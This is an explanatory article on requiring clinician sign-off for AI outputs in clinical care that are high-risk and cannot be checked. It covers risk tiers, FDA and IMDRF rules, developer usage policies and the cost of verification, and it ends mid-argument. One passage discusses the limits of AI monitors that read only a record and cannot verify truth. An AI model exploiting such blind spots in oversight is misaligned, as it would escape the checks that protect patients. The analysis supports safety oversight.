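# Mandatory human validation of AI outputs that are high-risk and cannot be checked, in clinical care

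## What the rule says and which outputs count as high-risk

Mandatory human validation is a safety rule for artificial intelligence (AI) in clinical care. It requires a qualified person to approve an AI output before anyone acts on it if the output could seriously harm a patient and nobody can independently check it in time. An output here is one thing that an AI system produces for one patient, such as a draft letter, a risk score, a classification of a scan or a proposed order. Validation is a qualified person's judgment that the output is fit to act on for that patient. The reviewer is the clinician who must approve, change or reject the output.

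The rule applies only to outputs that are both high-risk and unverifiable. An output is unverifiable if the reviewer has no adequate way to test it against evidence from outside the AI system before the decision is due.

Three examples show the range. Example A is a language model's draft reply to a patient who has written to the hospital to ask how to take a new medicine. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and a draft that tells one of them to take it daily could kill the patient. Example B is a score that software calculates from the vital signs and blood results of a patient on an ordinary ward, predicting that the patient will deteriorate within hours. Example C is a classification of a heart sound or an electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity) as normal or abnormal, based on features of the signal that the clinician cannot hear or see.

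Crossing the two conditions gives four combinations.

| | Someone can check the output in time | Nobody can check the output in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Use it, with spot checks. A letter confirming an appointment. | Use it as a suggestion. A guess at which of two phrasings a patient will find kinder. |
| **High risk** | Do the check and act on the result. Example A, with the prescription at hand. | The rule applies: a qualified human decides before anyone acts. Examples B and C, when no further test can come back in time. |

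High-risk outputs that can be checked are easy to confuse with those that can't, because a clinician often signs off on both. When an output can be checked, approval depends mostly on the check, and sometimes a program can do it, for instance by comparing the dose in a drafted reply with the dose on the prescription. When an output can't be checked, the reviewer has to rely on judgment instead. That is an odd thing to ask of a reviewer, and most of the problems with the rule come from it.

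### Where the rule comes from

The rule has no known founding document. It combines clinicians' risk frameworks, regulators' guidance and AI developers' usage policies, most of which require human validation based on risk alone.

The closest match to the two-condition rule comes from laboratory science. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) advises researchers to decide how carefully to check an output by considering whether anyone can check it independently, whether they know the field well enough to notice an error, and what happens if the output is wrong. Low-stakes outputs in the researcher's own field need a spot check. Outputs outside the researcher's expertise need an outside expert, even if they look reasonable. Sharpton and colleagues add that outputs in specialised fields tend to be both more dangerous and harder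 to check, because models have seen little training data there and so make more errors, and few people are qualified to catch them. Rare diseases seem the obvious clinical parallel.

Both conditions also appear in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), a set of design principles for AI systems that explain things to people. Its mock-up of a medication-interaction checker compares answers with structured drug references and flags severe cases for human confirmation. If the system cannot verify an explanation, it is meant to withhold it or pass it to a human. The principles are guidance for designers and do not specify who in a hospital would confirm the flagged cases.

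Other sources discuss both risk and whether outputs can be checked, but don't combine them into one criterion. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* lists questions to ask about a tool, including whether clinicians can verify or override its outputs. It then recommends human review for higher-risk decisions, regardless of the answer.

A task's complexity is not a very good guide to whether its output can be checked. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, classify tasks by both risk and complexity. They want strict human oversight for simple high-risk tasks, such as dispensing medication. For complex high-risk tasks, they want the human to lead and the AI to criticise. A pharmacist can check dispensing against the prescription. Labelling a heart sound normal or abnormal is, on its face, just as simple, but nobody at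 the bedside in example C can check the label.

### What "high-risk" means

An output is high-risk if it could cause serious or irreversible harm when it is wrong and someone acts on it. Four things bear on that: how likely the output is to be wrong, how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely someone is to catch the error before it does damage. They fit into a short formula. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, c the probability that someone catches a wrong output in time, and S the size of the harm if nobody does, with irreversible harm counting for more. Then, if staff act on the output,

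expected harm = p × (1 − c) × S.

In a hypothetical example, a model drafts medicine instructions and gets one in a hundred wrong. If a pharmacist checks every draft and catches nine in ten errors, one patient in a thousand receives a wrong instruction. If the same drafts go straight to patients' phones, one in a hundred does, which is ten times the risk.

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) breaks risk down in nearly the same way. The consequence of a decision depends on the severity of the harm, its probability, and whether someone can detect the error before the harm occurs. The paper separately considers the system's influence, which is how much weight its output carries next to other evidence. A deterioration score that a nurse reads alongside her own examination has less influence than one that summons the emergency team by itself. The paper also says that risk arises from using a system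 for a particular question, so a system has no risk level apart from its uses.

The formula is good for ranking outputs but less good for deciding whether the rule applies, because p is usually unknown for an individual output. A vendor may report that a classifier is right 98% of the time, but that is an average over past patients, and the current patient may be among the other 2%. If a low average p could exempt an output, the rule would miss the rare errors it is meant to stop. The threshold in the definition therefore depends on severity and reversibility, and the two probabilities help decide which high-risk outputs deserve the most attention.

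This definition depends heavily on the word "could". A letter with the wrong appointment date could, through a series of unlikely events, delay a cancer diagnosis. Unless "could" means that the error can lead to harm in a few realistic steps, every output in a hospital is high-risk. No source offers an exact cut-off, so a hospital that adopts the rule will have to use its judgment to set one.

The term c should include only the catches that would happen without the mandatory review, such as a pharmacy's routine check of every prescription. Otherwise, a hospital could call an output low-risk because a doctor reviews it, then drop the review because low-risk outputs do not need it, which would make the output high-risk again. The rule should therefore follow the order in *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, in which assessors rate the risk of a use before they count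 any safeguard and treat human review as a safeguard that needs its own validation. In *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in cardiovascular imaging, the extent of human oversight instead influences the risk rating, which then determines how much clinical validation the system needs.

### Risk tiers for language models

Clinicians have mostly turned these considerations into risk tiers. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026), written for Australian intensive care units, sets three questions for a clinician who wants to use a language model: whether an error could directly harm the patient, whether the decision is reversible if it is wrong, and whether acting on the output requires autonomous clinical judgment.

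If an error could not directly harm the patient, the task probably belongs in Tier 1, which covers drafts of discharge summaries, handover notes and teaching material. A clinician still reads these before use. Tier 2 covers tasks that inform clinical thinking without settling it, such as summarising a complicated patient for the ward round or condensing guidelines. The clinician verifies the output against the patient's record or an authoritative source, and a senior clinician reviews anything that informs management. If the task involves autonomous judgment, it belongs in Tier 3, where the instruction is to stop. Tier 3 includes drug dosing, ventilator settings, prognosis and triage. Devanand and colleagues would not allow language models to be used for these tasks except in governed research, however busy the unit is.

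The questions can imply different tiers for the same output. If an error could hurt the patient but staff could reverse it, the output belongs in Tier 2 or 3 by the harm question and Tier 1 by the reversibility question. The decision aid has no general way to combine these answers, though it places anything that informs a management decision in at least Tier 2. None of the questions is about checkability. The aid instead assumes that errors in the lower tiers are easy to detect. The six authors settled the tiers by discussion among themselves and describe the result as hypothesis-generating, so the tiers are evidence of little beyond what some experienced clinicians think.

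In 2026 BMJ Health & Care Informatics published another clinician-led framework for language models, with four risk tiers: low, moderate, high and critical. Low-risk uses include appointment scheduling and general patient education. Moderate-risk uses, such as summarizing a long record or warning of drug interactions, inform care without determining it. High-risk tools directly influence important decisions. They include risk models and automated replies to patients about their care plans, so examples A and B would both be high-risk. Autonomous diagnosis and prescribing fall in the critical tier, and the framework strongly discourages their routine use.

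Both scales place mandatory clinician review below the top tier. In the four-tier framework, the characteristic safeguard of the moderate tier is a clinician's confirmation before an output enters care. The high tier's requirements concern the tool: formal clinical validation, defined limits on its use, approval by a multidisciplinary group, and continuous monitoring. Devanand and colleagues likewise require clinician verification in Tier 2 and exclusion in Tier 3. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) follows the same pattern for language models that grade the output of other models. Its middle tier requires human verification before clinical use, and its top tier adds oversight by the US device regulator.

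These frameworks treat case-by-case review as enough for moderate risk but too little for high risk, though clinicians presumably still review outputs in the upper tiers. Anyone who relies mainly on human approval to protect against the most dangerous outputs expects more of it than these clinicians do.

### The regulators' matrix, and why a product's class is a different thing

Device regulators sort software by its intended use. The standard scheme comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators agree on common guidance. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's information has in the decision. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes three levels of weight. Software informs care when it offers treatment options or gathers data, drives care when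 it picks up early signs of disease or aids a diagnosis, and has the most weight when it diagnoses or treats.

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | IV | III | II |
| **Serious** | III | II | I |
| **Non-serious** | II | I | I |

Category IV is the highest. The scale, according to the FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, tracks how vital accurate information is for avoiding death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. (The FDA, the Food and Drug Administration, is the US device regulator.)

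Example B probably falls in Category III because it detects early signs of a critical condition. Example C is harder to place because its category can depend on how the maker describes the product. For a serious heart condition, software that aids a cardiologist's diagnosis is Category II and software that makes the diagnosis is Category III, even if both show the same classification on the screen. Neither axis of the matrix covers whether anyone can check the output.

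Example A may have no category if the maker of the drafting tool does not intend it as a medical device. Any category it did have would apply to the product as a whole. The same tool might draft "your appointment is at ten" and the methotrexate reply within a minute, and only the methotrexate reply could kill the patient.

*Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the EU's AI Act also classes medical AI as high-risk by whole product, including diagnostic tools and patient-management systems. Bignami and colleagues write that human oversight of every output is not always practical or necessary, and that oversight should be proportionate to the possible harm to the patient. Somebody would then have to grade outputs, or at least kinds of output, within a product that the law has already labelled. Language models make the product-level approach harder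 still. Under EU device law, as Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe it, the provider first states a clear intended use and then identifies the hazards that follow from it. A clear intended use is hard to state for a model that will answer almost any question.

The regulators have loosened the scheme somewhat. IMDRF (2025) followed the matrix with a longer document on software-specific risk. According to RAPS (2025), the professional society for regulatory affairs, the document is not meant as a checklist, and manufacturers should revisit the risk assessment as the software changes.

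In ultrasound, risk can be graded for each function of a product rather than for the product as a whole. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* puts AI guidance on how to hold the probe in the lowest risk class and automated measurements in a moderate one. For each measurement that enters the report, the sonographer checks whether the software placed its calipers on the right landmarks and whether the value is plausible given reference ranges and earlier scans. Example C has no calipers, so their placement cannot be checked.

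### What the AI developers require

The companies that sell the models have written their own review rules into their terms of use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, effective November 12, 2026, is close to the second half of the rule. A qualified person with the authority to change a "High-risk AI Recommendation" must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or is used to carry out a decision. A reviewer is qualified if they have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. The person who receives the advice must also be told that AI produced it.

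An output counts as high-risk because of its subject matter, whether or not anyone can check it. Anthropic's medical list covers diagnosing a condition, recommending or adjusting a treatment or dose, and interpreting someone's symptoms or test results for triage. A separate entry covers access to care, such as waitlist priority. The scope seems to have grown, although Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents the health and finance changes as clarifications. The previous version applied these requirements only to consumer-facing outputs and exempted dealings between businesses. The current text applies to anyone who uses the models to make such a recommendation, so it appears to cover a hospital's internal tools.

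The exclusions matter more for clinical work than the list does. Review is not required when the model explains advice that a qualified person has already given, when it produces an internal summary that is not itself the final recommendation, or when it makes certain decisions wholly in the patient's favour, such as approving insurance cover for care that a clinician has ordered. The first exclusion could apply to Example A. If the doctor has already prescribed methotrexate weekly, a reply about how to take it is arguably just an explanation of existing advice and would not need review, even though a wrong explanation is as dangerous as a wrong prescription. "Daily" could count as a new recommendation because the doctor never made it, but nobody would know that without reading the draft, and the exclusion removes that step.

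OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, have two relevant clauses. One forbids building or offering AI tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The other forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including medicine, without human review. High-stakes actions are those that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. OpenAI's two triggers are therefore whether the advice requires a licence and how much is at stake. Again, checkability is not a trigger. "Appropriate involvement" is also a looser standard than Anthropic's, since it could mean that a doctor reads every reply or only that one approved the tool's design a year ago.

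The licence clause predates its current wording. OpenAI adopted an earlier wording in October 2025 and told CTV News that this did not change its terms. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* presents such clauses as a way to shift liability from the developer to the user. They are contract terms, so a hospital that breaks Anthropic's can lose access to the models, but only if the company notices the breach.

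### A summary that leaves out one allergy

Suppose a language model writes a discharge summary. Every sentence in it is true, and it omits the patient's allergy to penicillin.

The sources disagree about how risky clinical summaries are. Devanand and colleagues put discharge summaries in Tier 1, the lowest. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of AI in the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment, counts case summaries among administrative tasks with minimal risk to patients. Anthropic's policy requires no review of summaries for internal use. The four-tier framework, however, puts discharge summaries in its high tier. *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* lists omitting high-risk information as a failure mode and keeps AI summaries as drafts until a responsible human has assessed them.

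On the definition above, this summary is high-risk if someone will prescribe from it, because the risk depends on how a document is used rather than on its type. The next doctor could realistically read it, see no allergy and give penicillin, and the patient could then die of an allergic reaction. The Tier 1 listing therefore fails the first question of its own framework, since an error here could directly harm the patient.

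The rule still does not apply, at least not for the doctor who discharges the patient, because the allergy is in the record. Comparing the summary with the allergy list takes seconds, and software could do it every time. Carefully reading the summary alone will not work, because nothing on the page shows that the allergy is missing. The summary is a high-risk output that someone can check, and a hospital that required a signature instead of this comparison would be choosing the weaker safeguard.

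The same summary might instead go to a rural clinic that has no access to the hospital's records, for a patient too confused to answer questions. The doctor there may have to choose an antibiotic within the hour, with nothing to check the summary against. The same text is therefore unverifiable for that doctor.

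## When an output cannot be independently checked

Whether an output can be checked depends on who reviews it, when the decision is due and what the hospital will spend on a check. For example, a discharging doctor can check a discharge summary that the rural doctor who receives it cannot.

Whether Example A can be checked can vary in all three ways. A pharmacist with the prescription open sees within seconds that the methotrexate reply should read "weekly". A receptionist working through the same inbox can't open prescriptions and may not know that a daily dose is dangerous. At two in the morning the pharmacist is at home, so nobody can check the draft until the pharmacy opens. The wait is harmless if the patient's next dose is on Friday, but could be harmful if the patient is about to take the tablets. A hospital could avoid the wait by paying for a night pharmacist.

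A hospital can't draw up one permanent list of unverifiable outputs, because whether an output can be checked depends on who reviews it and by when. A hospital can also make an output unverifiable by accident if it assigns the review to someone who has no access to the patient's record.

### Six reasons a check may be impossible

| Why the reviewer can't check the output | Example | What would make a check possible |
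|---|---|---|
| There is no agreed right answer | Advice on whether a very frail patient should have major surgery | Nothing. Someone has to choose. |
| The basis of the output is hidden | Example C, the heart-sound label | Evidence from elsewhere, such as a scan |
| There is no time | Example B, the deterioration score | A faster test or a later deadline |
| The reviewer lacks the expertise | A family doctor reading software's interpretation of a rare gene variant | A specialist |
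| Checking costs as much as doing the task | A one-page summary of a 600-page record | More staff, or a program that can make the comparison |
| The truth emerges only later | A five-year risk that a cancer will return | Waiting |

Often more than one reason applies. In example B, time is short and the outcome isn't known until later. A nurse who gets a high deterioration score can examine the patient and repeat the blood tests, but normal results this afternoon don't refute a forecast about tonight. Even by the next morning, it may not be clear whether the score was right. If the team gives fluids and antibiotics and the patient stays well, either the score was wrong or the treatment worked, and nobody at the bedside can tell which. A reviewer could handle hundreds of these alerts and learn little about when to trust them.

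An output can be verifiable even when its basis is hidden. A clinician who can't hear what the software detected in example C can still send the patient for an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, and compare the label with the scan. The label is unverifiable only when the scan can't be done before the decision. Likewise, a reader can see that the methotrexate draft contradicts the prescription without knowing how the language model produced it.

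An output can't really be checked when there is no agreed right answer. Two good surgeons with the same facts may disagree about how to treat a frail patient because they weigh extra months of life against months in hospital differently, and no test will show which of them is right. A person who approves the software's advice in such a case is making a choice, ideally with the patient, more than verifying an answer.

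Sharpton and colleagues draw the distinctions a little differently, using three dimensions: verifiability, expertise and the consequence of an error. They define verifiability by the kind of output. People can run code on known inputs and look up citations, but they cannot test interpretive claims in these ways. High-stakes work and anything intended for publication need systematic verification under this scheme. Sharpton and colleagues wrote for life-science researchers, who can usually delay a paper until a statistician has read it, and their dimensions do not include time, which a hospital ward would have to add.

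Their advice on testing a prompt carries over better to clinical care. They suggest trying the prompt on a case with a known answer. If it fails there, nobody should trust it on cases they can't check, and if it passes, failure is less likely but still possible. They also suggest giving the same prompt to models from different companies. Disagreement flags a claim to look into, but agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy. A second model is therefore a doubtful substitute for an independent check, since both models may have learned the same mistake from similar data.

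### What a check costs

Money and labour come into the definition because a check that nobody can afford is not available. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper on artificial general intelligence, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. In their model, the cost of automation rises with the complexity of the task and falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification is

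cost to verify = w × t / S,

where t is the time until the truth about the output comes out, S is the verifier's experience and w is the verifier's wage. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often anticipate an outcome without waiting for it. But experts also earn more. Suppose a consultant has twice a junior doctor's experience and three times the wage. The consultant's verification then costs one and a half times as much, although it is faster.

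Each task also has a verification budget, which is the most that anyone would pay to make it safe. If the cost exceeds the budget, the task is economically unverifiable. The model sorts tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

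Example A belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone as long as someone has the prescription. Examples B and C are in the Runaway Risk Zone when no test can come back in time. Catalini and colleagues expect that zone to grow, because computing gets cheaper faster than people gain experience. They also argue that firms will have an incentive to deploy AI there anyway, since a firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk.

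Their measure of the danger is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This can mislead because the two shares may cover different tasks. If AI could do half of a hospital's tasks and staff could verify only the other half, the measure would be zero, yet nobody could verify anything the AI did. The model's "verifiable share" counts only tasks that meet both conditions, so it seems the better number for a hospital to estimate.

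A more serious problem in clinical care is that the model treats waiting as a cost. This suits an investor who waits ten years to learn whether a company succeeds. In example B, however, the decision is due this afternoon, before anyone can measure tonight's blood pressure, and spending more would not change that. Money can pay for a second cardiologist or a scanner that runs at weekends, but a hospital also has to account for time, which is often scarcer. Catalini and colleagues offer a theory and no hospital data, so the formula is mainly useful for showing what a check depends on.

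Checks that are quick individually can also add up to a lot of work. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a series of small decisions and assumes that the effort of verifying them grows with their number, unless a machine can test whether they are correct. A better AI system then reduces the human effort per decision, but doubling the size of the task still doubles the total effort. Liang acknowledges that this result is largely built into the assumptions. The way errors accumulate over a long task is more informative. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. At that accuracy per entry, most AI-written medication histories with 100 entries could contain an error, and a reviewer who read only ten entries would usually miss it.

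Omissions are harder to find, because the effort grows with the length of the source. To be sure that a one-page summary leaves out nothing important, a doctor has to read all 600 pages of the record, and could have written the summary in that time. A program that only compares the summary with the allergy list would not detect that the summary left out a nurse's remark from years ago about a rash after an antibiotic.

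### The US legal test: can the clinician review the basis?

US device law has a test that looks very similar to checkability. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act), which Congress added in 2016, takes some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet all four of its criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
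2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, describes how developers can meet the fourth criterion. They should state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs, including how to obtain them and how good the data must be. They should also explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the patients in the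 data resemble their own. The output should show what is known and unknown about the particular patient, such as a missing blood result. Developers may take another approach if it also lets the clinician review the basis for the output.

Two of the FDA's example programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. Neither is for urgent use, but only the cancer program meets the criterion. It gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises the strength of each and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program fails because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. Another program, which recommends follow-up after a mammogram, fails despite having learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinical sites, because its developer doesn't adequately disclose which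 inputs it uses or which variables drove the recommendation.

Software for time-critical decisions fails the FDA's criterion for independent review, however much its developer discloses, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that urgency worsens automation bias, because people who must act quickly can't properly consider other information. They may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because they received no alert.

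Whether the FDA enforces device requirements on a program can depend solely on how soon the predicted event would occur. The FDA does not intend to enforce them on a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if it meets the other criteria. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains under FDA oversight as a device.

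Example B fails for this reason, and the FDA's list of devices includes software that detects signs of deterioration and alerts a clinician. Example C fails on the first criterion because it analyses a signal, so it would legally be a device even with a perfect explanation. Example A is harder to classify. The FDA interprets the law as covering software that gives recommendations to patients, but a clinician may read and correct this draft before the patient sees it, so the developer could argue that the clinician is the user.

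In its examples of software that meets the criterion, the FDA assumes that the clinician will have enough time and training to assess the studies. The agency judges software by its intended use, before anyone knows how busy the clinic will be. A program can meet the criterion by supplying the study reports, but an oncologist with ten minutes for each patient can't read them.

Software that fails the test still meets the definition of a device, so the FDA oversees it. It may need FDA clearance or approval before sale, although the agency chooses not to enforce the requirements for some software. Neither passing nor failing the test itself requires a doctor or nurse to approve each output. A hospital that wants this sign-off has to find a requirement for it elsewhere or create one.

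The US law and the mandatory validation rule address the same problem differently. The law relies on clinicians when they can review the basis of a recommendation and requires regulatory oversight when they can't. The validation rule instead relies on clinicians when they can't check the output. A hospital can combine regulatory oversight with clinician validation, but the structure of the US law doesn't support the idea that a clinician's approval is enough in such cases.

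### The end of the federal disclosure duty

Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), had required much of the same information for a different purpose. It runs a programme that certifies electronic health record software. From January 2025, developers of certified software that offered predictive tools had to give users 31 facts about each tool. These covered who built and paid for it, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performed in validation. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) explains that the definition of a predictive tool did not depend on the tool's risk, so the requirements applied to low-stakes tools as well as deterioration scores.

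In October 2026 ONC ended both duties, effective December 28. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents its changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. The disclosure duty was part of a larger cut. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven.

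Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, lists ONC's reasons for dropping the disclosures: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance was expensive, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the disclosures' main readers were hospital procurement, governance and safety teams.

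A nurse could not use any of the 31 facts to determine whether tonight's deterioration score is right, since they describe the tool and not the patient. But when nobody can check an individual output, the tool's record on past patients is most of the available evidence, and a committee needs that record to decide whether the score should be used on the ward at all. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get it.

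Nonalgorithmic also argues that many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's device review, leaving the nondiscrimination rule as their only federal minimum. This seems slightly too strong, because a developer who relies on the fourth criterion to avoid device regulation still has a reason to disclose the basis of each recommendation. However, the FDA's list is not binding, and the agency would have to notice that a developer had ignored it.

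A hospital can gather some evidence of its own by recording how often its reviewers change an output. Nonalgorithmic cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment before the patient receives it. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human clinical review raised the approval rate to 84%, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases that the AI had not approved. This high rate of disagreement does not show whether the AI or the reviewers were right.

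### Reviewing the basis and confirming the answer

The fourth criterion concerns the basis of a recommendation, whereas "unverifiable" in the validation rule concerns whether anyone can test the recommendation itself. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) makes a similar distinction between auditing a process and auditing its output. In its example, an AI system writes code for an economic model. The code may run without errors even if it is based on wrong assumptions about the market, so someone should inspect those assumptions as well as the result.

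In clinical care, it is often possible to review the basis for an output or to check the answer, but not both. An oncologist with enough time can read every study behind the cancer program's ranking, agree with all of it, and still not know until weeks into treatment whether the drug will shrink this patient's tumour. With the heart-sound label, the clinician can't review the basis, but an echocardiogram can confirm the answer. The cancer ranking could therefore fall outside device law and still need mandatory validation, because it is high-risk and nobody can test it before the decision.

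*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful to a reviewer only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. The paper proposes this to account for a confusing set of experiments in which explanations often failed to make people and AI together perform better than either alone. In many of the settings studied, the explanations did not help people verify anything. The paper also argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation.

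A drug-interaction warning that quotes the relevant line of the drug's official labelling passes their test, because the clinician can look up the line. A coloured map showing which part of a chest X-ray influenced a classifier mostly doesn't, because the radiologist still has to work out whether the highlighted shadow is pneumonia. In example C, a list of the sound frequencies behind the label would be even less useful to someone who can't hear them. Sharpton and colleagues warn that a language model's visible reasoning can encourage unwarranted trust, because each step may follow from a false premise.

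One reply is that an explanation can give grounds for rejecting an output without confirming one. If a nurse learns from the explanation that a deterioration score was calculated without a potassium result, or that its developer never tested it on pregnant patients, the nurse has reason to distrust the score without knowing the correct one. Much of the FDA's list seems to serve this purpose. Fok and Weld could answer that noticing a missing input is partial verification. That may be fair, but the more broadly they define "verification", the less their claim rules out. The narrower claim, that explanations seldom let a reviewer confirm an unverifiable output, is close to true by definition and matters most for the validation rule.

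Another reply is that a reviewer may be able to rely on a tool sensibly without verifying each answer. Fok and Weld themselves distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by its strategy. Suppose that three in ten high deterioration scores on a ward are correct, and that an unnecessary visit from the emergency team does little harm compared with a missed deterioration. A nurse who calls the team for every high score will be wrong seven times in ten if judged by outcome, but calling every time may well be the right strategy. The nurse needs to know the score's track record to choose that strategy, and an explanation of an individual score would add very little.

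## The case for requiring a human decision, premise by premise

A nurse who calls the emergency team for every high deterioration score may be using the best strategy available, but that strategy doesn't need a nurse. The hospital could connect the score directly to the team's pagers. Supporters of the mandatory validation rule therefore have to explain what a human decision adds in each case. The reasons they give fit together as an argument with six premises:

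1. Some high-risk outputs are wrong.
2. Acting on a wrong one can cause grave harm.
3. No independent check will stop the error before someone acts on it.
4. A qualified human who reviews the output can lower the expected harm, or must answer for the decision in any case.
5. The benefit of the review exceeds its cost.
6. If clinicians could choose which outputs to review, too many would go unreviewed.

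If all six premises are true, a hospital should require a qualified human to approve every high-risk AI output that cannot be checked. Premise 4 makes one claim about harm and another about responsibility, and a person can accept either without the other. Someone who accepts only the claim about responsibility has to count something other than prevented harm as the benefit in premise 5.

### Errors, harm and the missing check

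Few people would deny that some outputs are wrong. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that language models tested by Harvard researchers on several stages of clinical reasoning were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible diagnoses. The more serious objection to premise 1 is that errors may become too rare to justify reviewing every output. Even one fatal error in a thousand may still be worth preventing, but rare errors are also harder for people to catch. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system is nearly always right, and then miss its few errors.

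Premise 2 is plainly true of a wrong dose but less clearly true of an alarm. A falsely high deterioration score usually leads only to an unnecessary visit from the emergency team, unless the team starts a risky treatment because of the score. Rejecting a correct high score, or leaving it in a queue for approval, is often worse. The rule blocks action until a human approves, so it protects the patient only if waiting is safer than acting.

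A supporter could reply that the rule covers only outputs that could do serious harm if wrong. In example B, these are mostly falsely low scores, which can leave a sick patient unobserved. But a low score normally triggers no alert, so nobody receives it for approval. To cover these outputs, a hospital would have to ask someone to approve every low score on the ward, several times a day.

For the reviewer, premise 3 is true of unverifiable outputs by definition. A critic might still suggest having another AI system check them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on making AI knowledge open to human inspection, describe the usual methods: asking a model the same question several times and keeping the most frequent answer, estimating its confidence, or having one model grade another. They object that these methods measure the state of the models, not whether the answer is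 true. If a model has consistently learned a wrong dose, it will repeat that dose in every sample.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on overseeing autonomous AI, proves a related limit. If two cases leave exactly the same record but call for different verdicts, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record can't resolve the ambiguity. The paper's example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists. A clinical equivalent would be two patients with identical ECG traces and notes, only one of whom has a diseased heart.

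The proof rules out only a monitor that is right every time. A program that caught nine errors in ten would still be very useful on a ward, so premise 3 is safest as a claim about certainty. The proof also applies to people. A cardiologist who reads only the same trace and notes can't tell the two patients apart either. The best argument for premise 3 is therefore also an argument against premise 4, unless the cardiologist has information from outside the record.

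### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer can contribute four things, and they depend to different degrees on whether anyone can check the output.

| Contribution | Example | If nobody can check the output |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors | A pharmacist notices that a draft reply gives a daily dose of methotrexate | Mostly lost, though a reviewer may notice an implausible value or a missing input |
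| Knowledge of the patient that the system lacks | A nurse knows that the patient climbed the stairs just before the pulse reading | Survives for patients about whom someone has such knowledge |
| Power to refuse or to order a test | A cardiologist postpones treatment until after an echocardiogram | Survives, but the reviewer has little to guide its use |
| Accountability | A doctor explains the decision to the family | Survives, though it is unclear how much the doctor can fairly answer for |

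Most people who ask for a human in the loop probably want that person to catch errors. AHRQ describes the clinician as the "final filter" for AI outputs and adds that this approach depends on effective and consistent review, which humans don't always provide. The next section covers how often clinicians catch errors in experiments. They are likely to catch a smaller share of errors in outputs that nobody can check than in outputs generally, because they have less to compare them with.

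Knowledge of the patient is more promising because it comes from outside the system. But if the nurse's knowledge about the stairs were enough to show that the score was wrong, the score would have been checkable and the rule would not have applied. Such knowledge therefore matters when it changes how likely the output is to be right without proving it right or wrong. These cases are probably common, but no source reports how often they occur.

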